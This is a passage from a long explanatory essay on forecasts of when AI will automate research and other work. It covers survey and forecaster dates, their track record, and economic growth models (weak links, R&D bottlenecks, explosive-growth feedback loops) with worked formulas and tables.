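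The gap is short because these forecasters expect AI that automates coding to speed up the rest of AI research, which would then produce AI that can do other work. Lifland's estimate of the gap is shorter than that of the group's computer model, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His colleague Brendan Halstead makes a similar adjustment by limiting the gap to two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case some steps have to happen one after another, however many AIs are available.

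In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave median dates for Automated Coder of January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead). All three forecasters assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had previously been unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters had made this assumption while its published materials implied the opposite. Some of the change in the forecasters' dates since the start of the year could therefore come from forecasting a slightly different event.

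By November, the forecast dates had moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The same forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. On these forecasts, a milestone confined to AI research and one that covers virtually all cognitive work could fall within about a year of each other.

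The main reason for the change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold increase. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the model Lifland and colleagues use had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent.

They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of faster work gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times instead of a doubling, and its estimate of AI's contribution was a guess. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, there is much less reason to move the dates.

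These forecasts can't show that automating AI research leads quickly to automating everything else, because the forecasters already believe that it does and built that belief into their model. Their dates show how small the gap between the two becomes for someone who accepts the argument. Thomas Kwa's simpler model at METR puts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032 but doesn't forecast the automation of other work.

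### Definition, wording and forecaster

The table collects the main dates. Those for 2018 add each median number of years to the year of the survey.

| Definition | Who | When asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of paid tasks | Conference attendees (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 2018 | 2028 |
| 90 percent of paid tasks | The same people | 2018 | 2043 |
| 99 percent of paid tasks | The same people | 2018 | 2068 |
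| Every task (HLMI) | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2022 | 2060 |
| Every occupation (full automation of labor) | AI researchers | 2022 | 2164 |
| Every task (HLMI) | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (full automation of labor) | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
| Coding at the leading AI company (Automated Coder) | Lifland | January 2026 | Early 2032 |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 |
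| 99 percent of AI research tasks | Kwa's model | 2026 | About 2032 |
| Every non-physical occupation, 90 percent of tasks in each | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 |
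| AI research (Superhuman AI Researcher) | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | During 2027 |
| TED-AI | The same people | November 2026 | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |

The effect of definition is clearest in two forecasts where the same people dated two milestones, knowing that one was harder. The 2018 respondents put 25 years between the milestones of 90 and 99 percent of tasks, and Lifland put three years between Automated Coder and TED-AI. The gaps differ so much partly because the 2018 respondents expected everything to take longer. The harder milestone doubled their wait, from 25 years to 50, and lengthened Lifland's by about half, from six years to nine.

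The wording of a question can matter as much as the definition. In 2023, asking respondents for probabilities instead of years doubled the predicted wait for HLMI, even though the definition was the same. Wording must also explain an unknown part of the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, since the stricter definition received the earlier date. The gap is therefore not a good estimate of how much longer the last few fields of science will take.

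The choice of forecaster matters even more in some comparisons. In April 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was around mid-2033, while LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a milestone that is easier in some ways. LEAP's milestone requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, whereas TED-AI must match top experts, and it lets people keep a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The panel's condition about agreement could explain a few years of the roughly 17-year gap, but hardly all of it.

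People who agree on a definition and use the same model can still disagree about how likely a long wait is. In their August forecasts for Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians 26 months apart. But the dates by which they gave a 90 percent chance were more than 40 years apart, April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91 percent of Anthropic staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Just over half of the staff and 5 percent of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. Both groups were more likely to expect one great discovery than the near-complete automation of their own jobs. However, the gap between the groups on the second question reflects differences in their work as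 well as in their views of AI, because "my own work" means mostly computer work at an AI company but may mean nursing or roofing elsewhere.

The definition can also change unnoticed between one person's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020. The first two dates are inferred from forecasts about human-level AI. The third refers to a "point of no return", which could come before AI matches people at everything. Some of the apparent 20-year shift during 2020 may therefore be due to the change in milestone.

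Real changes of opinion are easier to see when forecasters use similar definitions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares such forecasters, though its author admits that the fit is a stretch for some. Most who revised their dates between 2025 and early 2026 made them later, but everyone who revised them between January and April 2026 made them earlier. The forecasters were probably reacting to the same news, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than if each had relied on different information.

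### The forecasters' record

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in the next round, in December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median of about 2054. OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after that round.

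When an event happens early, the test of a forecast is the probability it gave to a date that early. Arrival before the median date doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, because half of all events should arrive before their median dates. Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

Forecasts of test scores were also too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, his forecast for the end of 2026 was 23 percent, well above the average for the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AI had reached 53 percent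 by the end of 2025.

LEAP's panelists did somewhat better on a question about longer tasks, but their forecasts were soon out of date as well. They estimated the longest software task, measured in human expert time, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

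These misses are not independent. Todd explains that AI began improving faster in 2024 and that in early 2025 he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on mathematics, coding and long tasks for the same reason. The record is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the new trend, but it contains fewer separate mistakes than the number of failed forecasts suggests.

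The panel's ratings of AI's importance rose only slightly. Its members rate the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. LEAP's 2050 date also comes from that spring, before OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes solution, so the same people might well give an earlier date now.

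The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later revised to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when, as Todd points out, Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Kokotajlo's own median for Automated Coder moved about two years earlier between January and August, and a forecaster whose dates keep moving in one direction should consider whether the next revision will go the same way.

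Nearly all of these tests involve mathematics or software, so they are much weaker evidence about the dates for ecology or clinical medicine. Forecasters have also been right about some of AI's wider effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and that none had appeared.

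## Growth when unautomated work limits the rest

By late 2026, AI's successes in mathematics had had no large effect on GDP or employment. A possible explanation from economists is that producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the tasks that nobody can speed up limit total output. If the same is true of science, AI could automate most fields while the economy keeps growing at roughly its usual rate.

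### Weak links

The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which failure at one task can destroy the value of all the others. In 2011, Chad Jones applied similar reasoning to economic development. A problem at one point in a chain of production, such as unreliable electricity, can hold back everything that depends on it.

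In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones extended the argument to AI. They drew on Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. They suggested that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. In their model, growth could still explode if AI did every task in both production and research.

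### How scarce tasks limit output

Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have tried to put numbers on this. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe production with two equations:

$$Y_t = Z_t\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\, Y_{it}^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$$Y_{it} = \psi^{K}_{it}K_{it} + \psi^{L}_{it}L_{it}$$

Y_t is total output in year t, and Y_it is the amount of task i done that year. Jones and Tonetti number the tasks continuously from 0 to 1. The integral adds them up, and α_i is the importance of each. K_it and L_it are the machines and labour used for task i, and the two ψ terms are how much of the task one unit of each can do. Z_t covers productivity changes that aren't specific to any task, such as better quality.

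Within a task, machines can fully replace people, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from people to machines. Replacing one task with another is much harder. For example, a car factory with unlimited engines but no tyres can't produce a drivable car. Jones and Tonetti therefore set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one, which makes every task essential.

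Suppose AI makes some tasks, A, unlimited and nothing happens to the rest, B. With Z_t equal to 1 and σ equal to one half, the exponents become −1 and the model reduces to

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\alpha_A}{Y_A} + \frac{\alpha_B}{Y_B}.$$

Let s be the share of all costs that goes on the A tasks. In a competitive market, the A term makes up the same share of the right-hand side, so the B term equals (1 − s)/Y. When Y_A becomes unlimited, the A term falls to zero and only the B term remains. The new level of output, Y′, is therefore given by

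$$\frac{1}{Y'} = \frac{1-s}{Y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{Y'}{Y} = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

For other values of σ below one, the gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows the maximum output as a multiple of its original level.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.009 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
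| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ is one half, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent, and by less if σ is lower. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI doing all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, that would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3 in their draft of March 2026, and a later draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Studies of how easily machines replace labour mostly give estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be no higher than these estimates, because the studies also pick up firms handing more tasks to machines. They also note that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 percent in the late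 1990s to 3.0 percent, when it should have risen if the elasticity were above one.

The gains in the table are one-time changes in the level of output. If the economy takes twenty years to double its output in this way, growth is about 3.5 percentage points higher for those twenty years and then returns to its earlier rate. We therefore can't infer much about growth from the size of a gain unless we also know how long it takes to arrive.

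This bears on the disagreement between Karnofsky and Vinding about the final stage of automation. With σ at one half, raising the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten. If that took a century, it would add about 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the usual growth rate in rich countries. If it took ten years, it would add 26 percent a year. Vinding could be right that the pace would feel familiar, but only if the last tasks are slow to automate.

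The formula also assumes that the people and machines AI displaces don't move to the remaining work. If AI took over work that makes up half of all costs, and the displaced people and machines were equally good at the other half, output would quadruple instead of doubling. At 90 percent, it would rise a hundredfold. In practice, few displaced programmers could become surgeons, so the actual increase is probably somewhere between what the formula gives and what full reallocation would give.

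### How much automation contributed to past growth

To estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an AI tool from OpenAI. For each industry, they had it list at least a hundred tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential both in 1950 and today, such as attaching tyres to cars. They then asked it how far machines had taken over each task by various dates, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

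On this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines were therefore doing most of the tasks by 1975, but growth did not speed up. This gives reason to doubt that automating most scientific fields would bring a visible change, although most of the tasks measured involved making and selling goods rather than doing research.

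Jones and Tonetti break down the growth of total factor productivity as follows:

$$\text{productivity growth} = b + s_K\,(g_K - g_L)$$

Here b is what growth would be if machines improved no faster than people, s_K is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital, and g_K − g_L is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For private business between 1950 and 2023, b was at most −0.1 percent a year, s_K averaged 0.35, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. These values give productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year.

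A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. Growth comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have improved. Automation therefore accounts for most past growth if we include these later improvements, and none if we count only the switch.

To estimate how much growth came from automating more tasks, Jones and Tonetti imagined that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become extremely cheap at the same third of tasks, so capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. In the computer industry, only 20 percent would have disappeared if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1987.

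The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. When Jones and Tonetti presented the work in February 2026, they put automation's share of past growth at "around half", according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The result also depends heavily on the AI tool's estimate of how fast automation went. If it went half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case.

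It is hard to say how reliable the tool was. Under the published instructions for the car industry, it had to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, presumably because someone adapted them from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary, but not whether they share a bias.

### Two simulated futures

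To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, the resulting ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In the March 2026 draft, if AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060.

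As Conversable Economist points out, AI can't create more land, so infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect the real path to be a mixture.

Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed between versions. The January 2026 version put incomes in 2060 at 19 percent above trend, and the March draft put them at 13 percent. In slides Chad Jones presented in May, growth is 2.6 percent if AI continues past trends, up from 2.5 in the March draft. In the faster case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the long exponential improvement in computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10.

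Jones and Tonetti also compare a version in which people always have to do the last 3 percent of tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. If AI continues past trends, growth in the two versions is indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a forecaster could be wrong about whether AI will ever automate the last 3 percent and still be right about growth for the rest of this century. After those 75 years, growth explodes if machines can do everything. Otherwise, it falls towards the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

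### Bottlenecks within research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to a single research project. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. If AI becomes unlimited at everything it and other machines do, and the elasticity between research tasks is one half, progress can speed up by at most

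$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho\,(1-s)}\right)^{2}.$$

ρ is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do, and s is the share of the budget originally spent on machines, which Jones sets at one third. The expression is squared because the laboratory can stop paying for whatever has become free and spend the money on the remaining tasks.

If AI takes over no human tasks, ρ is 1 and progress can at most slightly more than double, even with perfect machines. If AI can replace only half of the machines' work, because it can't replace equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, the gain is 44 percent. With perfect machines, taking over a quarter of human tasks raises the limit to 4 times, half raises it to 9 times, and 90 percent raises it to 225 times.

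Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. To meet that threshold, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent it was. If it automated 80 percent of them, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

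Jones takes his estimate of the elasticity from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a value of about one half for the typical field. But the study looked at how differences between the people on a team affected the team's results, and changes in machines may have different effects. Jones also gives an example from his own work. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

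Progress in one field also has to combine with progress in others before it raises living standards. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. The slowest task may limit what a laboratory can produce, and the slowest field may then limit the economy. AI that made chip design a hundred times faster would do little for someone whose main problem was the cost of housing or nursing care.

Even a small acceleration would matter over a long period. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years. But growth over 150 years would hardly settle whether a forecast for the 2030s had come true.

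### Most work is not research

Another argument for breadth is that research accounts for a small part of growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, estimates that research produced only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year. Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, which Erdil and Barnett double to include public research. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more machinery and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

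Some researchers estimate that a 1 percent increase in labour across the economy raises output about five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. So they think even an AI that could do all research would create more value by doing all other work.

This estimate may be too low for research. A new idea can spread for decades, and some of the gains credited to new machinery exist only because someone invented it. Erdil and Barnett therefore also consider an estimate that attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research. Research then matters about half as much as labour, instead of a fifth as much, and the conclusion still holds but by a much smaller margin.

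They also doubt that AI will automate research before ordinary jobs. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks did. Those five include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI with the dexterity, planning and teamwork needed for the remaining tasks could probably do most other jobs too.

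Events since 2025 support part of this. AI solved famous problems in mathematics while people still did most ordinary jobs, so AI can automate research that depends almost entirely on reasoning before it automates most other work. This isn't evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view of medicine, where people still have to prepare the samples. Their argument is strongest against forecasts that AI will automate every field of science and leave the rest of the economy mostly unchanged.

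### Whether the past is a good guide

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. But people can accept the weak-link model and still reject the growth forecast drawn from it. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Chad Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks the model would produce this figure if it assumed earlier automation.

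The objection is that a century of automation relied on machines built for particular jobs, such as combine harvesters, so engineers had to automate each task separately and left the hardest until last. AI that learns one task can apply some of what it learned to the next. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such systems.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, because he or she expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by then. The blogger considers this difference the source of nearly all the disagreement. If so, the two sides could settle most of it by tracking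 how well robots do physical work, without first agreeing on σ.

Bayesian Investor goes too far in saying that the elasticity, σ, stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Something else, such as energy, would then limit growth, and σ would still determine how tightly. That limit might be much higher, however, because robots can build more power stations, while nobody can quickly train more electricians.

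People can also find ways around a task that AI can't do. Online shops, for example, removed the need to show customers to the right shelf without automating that job. If AI couldn't run a kindergarten or play professional football, firms could still expand mines, factories and data centres, which need neither. A fixed list of essential tasks can make such activities look like limits on growth when they are just work that people would keep doing.

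Jones and Tonetti partly account for such workarounds. They treat a new method as a better way of doing an old task, so a farmer who replaces an ox with a satellite-guided tractor is still tilling the soil. Their historical figures therefore already include the workarounds people found, and growth still stayed near 2 percent. We can't tell from these figures how many more AI would find if it searched for them in every industry at once.

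### Growth at the majority and every-field dates

We can apply the gain formula to the ten invented fields, using their shares of the value of research. Suppose research in one field is a weak link for research in the others, with σ at one half, and each field's output becomes unlimited when AI automates it. Total research output could then reach the following multiples of its original level.

| Year | Field that AI automates | Share of research value automated | Largest multiple of research output |
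|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | Materials science (majority date) | 57% | 2.3 |
| 2036 | Biology | 69% | 3.2 |
| 2042 | Social science | 72% | 3.6 |
| 2045 | Clinical medicine | 98% | 50 |
| 2050 | Ecology (every-field date) | 100% | No limit |

At the majority date, research output has little more than doubled. The size of the increase also depends on which six fields AI automates first. The six least valuable fields make up 30 percent of research, and automating them would raise output by a factor of 1.4. The six most valuable make up 88 percent, and automating them would raise it by a factor of 8.3. Both outcomes meet the majority definition, so a forecaster who knows only that AI has automated most fields can't say whether growth should change noticeably.

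This fits Chad Jones's view that faster growth requires automating the "vast majority" of weak links, though he thinks harm could come sooner. In the example, the large increase comes in 2045, when automating clinical medicine brings the total to nine of the ten fields. A 90 percent threshold would identify that year whether it measured the number of fields or their value.

The last limit in the model disappears at the every-field date, but much of the change comes earlier. Research could already be at 50 times its original level in 2045, and if the automation of ecology were delayed from 2050 to 2090, research could stay at that level for another 45 years.

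It is also unclear whether ecology belongs in the calculation. The formula treats every field as essential to all the others, but better computer chips don't depend on better counts of woodland birds. An every-field definition predicts growth well only if its list leaves out fields that the rest of the economy can do without. To draw up that list, we need to know which fields depend on which, and a field that seems dispensable now could become essential if AI changes what other researchers need from it.

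## Growth when a few fields speed up their own progress

Progress in one field can speed up progress in others, whereas in a weak-link model a field matters mainly because it can hold the others back. Better chips, for example, let a company run more AI researchers for the same money, and those researchers can then work on chips, medicines or anything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a growth model around such links. In the model's simplest version, AI has to automate only 13 percent of the tasks in each part of the economy to make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

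### Two feedback loops

The model has three research sectors. Software research finds algorithms that get more work out of the same chips, hardware research improves the chips, and general research covers everything else that makes the economy more productive. Once AI does some of the work in these sectors, better software and chips amount to a larger research workforce in all three, which is called the technological loop.

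In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, who raise output again. Economies already reinvest part of what they produce. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson and colleagues explain that this reinvestment has diminishing returns and can't make growth explode while machines still need people to work with them. If AI can do some of the tasks, reinvestment can add labour as well as machines.

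Ideas get harder to find as a technology improves, which slows both loops. The model represents this with a number, β, for each sector. When a technology becomes twice as good, researchers must multiply their effort by 2 to the power of β to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chip hardware and 3.1 for general research, using earlier studies of how much effort past progress took. So after each doubling, effort has to double in software, rise by about 15 percent in hardware and increase more than eightfold in general research.

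### The condition for explosive growth

The mathematician Irving J. Good wrote in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Aghion and colleagues later reduced the question to a single number, which determined whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder. Davidson and colleagues replace that number with a sum over sectors:

$$\frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{\beta_A\,\ell} + f_Y > 1$$

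Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated: f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, f_A in general research and f_Y in the production of goods and services. Labour's share of national income is ℓ. We divide the automated share of each research sector by how fast ideas there get harder to find, and for general research we also divide by ℓ. We then add f_Y without dividing it, because production involves no search for ideas. Growth is explosive if the total exceeds one.

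Each term measures how much further growth in the AI workforce results from an initial increase, as a fraction of that increase. Suppose the workforce grows by 1 percent. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, total research effort in hardware rises by 0.2 percent. Dividing by 0.2 gives chips that are eventually 1 percent better, and these can run 1 percent more AI workers, so the further increase is as large as the first. Software research also produces a further increase of the same size, but only if AI does every task.

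General research produces much weaker feedback. Even if AI does all the research, 1 percent more effort raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent. The economy then adds machinery and buildings as it gets richer, which is why the formula divides by labour's share. If that share is 60 percent, output and spending on chips both rise by about 0.54 percent, roughly half the original increase in effort.

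When the sum is below one, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate, which can still be much higher than before. A sum of 0.5 eventually turns a 1 percent boost into about 2 percent, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on approaches 2. A sum of 0.9 turns it into about 10 percent, so growth rises steeply as the sum gets close to one. In the full model, Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector doubles the growth rate of output, and automating 13 percent is enough for an explosion.

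### Which fields reach the line

The first four cases in the table come from Davidson and colleagues. The last two rows are calculations from their formula, with labour's share set at 60 percent.

| What AI automates | Sum |
|---|---|
| 13% of tasks in every sector | About 1 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | About 1 |
| 20% of hardware research alone | 1 |
| 100% of software research alone | 1 |
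| 100% of general research alone | 0.54 |
| 100% of general research and 46% of production | 1 |

Automating all software research only just reaches the threshold, so with a slightly higher β it would not. Automating general research alone falls well below the threshold, although general research includes nearly all of what people ordinarily call science. To reach the threshold, AI would also have to automate almost half of the work of producing goods and services.

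If AI did all the work of production, output could keep growing quickly even without new ideas, because machines could build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models from several branches of economics and found that this would change growth dramatically. Their result supports Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation, since it doesn't depend on which researchers AI replaces.

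For growth of this kind, which fields AI automates can matter more than how many, as the ten invented fields show. Suppose AI automates mathematics, chemistry, materials science, biology, social science, clinical medicine and ecology, but does nothing in software, AI research or chip design. It has then automated seven of the ten fields, which meets a majority definition, but the sum is at most 0.54. If AI instead did only a fifth of hardware research, it would have automated no fields, but the sum would be 1.

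Real fields overlap more than this. Chip makers depend on chemistry and materials science, so some work in those fields is also hardware research, and automating it would count for more. A forecaster using the formula would have to group research by what it improves, and few university departments or official lists are organized that way.

### Weights based on returns to research

The condition has the same form as a value-weighted definition, except that the weights come from returns to research instead of spending. If fully automated, software research would contribute 1 to the sum (15 percent of the total weight), hardware research 5 (76 percent) and general research 0.54 (8 percent). Without any automation of production, the threshold for explosive growth is about 15 percent of the total weight.

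Weights based on spending would be almost the reverse, because medicine and ordinary software receive far more money than chip research. A cure for a common cancer would save many lives but do little to increase the number of AI researchers, so returns-based weights are suitable only for a milestone meant to predict accelerating growth.

They are also sensitive to errors in the estimates, since each weight is one divided by an estimated β. If β for hardware were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the contribution of hardware research would fall from 5 to 2.5. AI would then have to automate 40 percent of hardware research to reach the line if it automated nothing else, or about 20 percent of tasks if it automated every sector equally. The estimate of 0.2 reflects decades in which chips improved at a steady pace. If engineers are now closer to physical limits, future improvements may take much more effort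 than past ones did.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all of software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. In the formula, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research about 0.03, for a total of about 1.33. Most of the excess over the threshold of 1 therefore comes from automating 5 percent of chip research.

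The simulation assumes this level of automation, so it doesn't forecast when AI will reach it. It also leaves out weak links and, like Jones and Tonetti's faster case, whatever limit would keep output from becoming infinite.

Crossing the line doesn't by itself make growth fast. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate g multiplied by x to the power of ε, where ε is a small positive number. It becomes infinite after

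$$T = \frac{1}{g\,\varepsilon}$$

years. If growth starts at 50 percent a year and ε is 0.3, this takes about 7 years. If ε is 0.03, it takes 67. If ε is 0.3 but growth starts at 3 percent a year, as it might for a whole economy, it takes 111. These numbers are invented, but they show why Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold might need many decades to explode. Their own simulation can be quick because AI starts fast: since 2012, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

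In the simulated world, AI would have automated one field completely and hardly touched any other when growth began to accelerate. An every-field or majority milestone would still be far off, so only a single-field milestone could have served as a warning. AI might well automate other fields later in the six years, but the simulated acceleration doesn't depend on that.

### Adding weak links

The 13 percent threshold depends on how easily one task can make up for another. Davidson and colleagues' base model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at one, so a 1 percent increase in AI labour on a given set of tasks raises output by a fixed percentage, however much AI labour there already is. When σ is below one, that percentage shrinks as AI labour grows.

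If a set of tasks accounts for 13 percent of costs and AI increases the amount of them done while everything else stays the same, total output rises to the following multiples of its original level.

| Amount of the automated tasks | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 | 1.15 |

For a doubling, the two assumptions give nearly the same answer. Their answers differ much only when AI labour becomes extremely abundant, which is the situation both kinds of model are supposed to describe. An economist with data only on modest changes could therefore find it hard to tell which assumption was right.

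Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important to the economics of AI. With σ below one, automating a fixed share of tasks short of 100 percent cannot keep growth accelerating. In an extension of their model, however, AI keeps taking over new tasks. If it does so fast enough, the human share of tasks shrinks quickly enough to offset the fading effect of automation, and growth can still explode.

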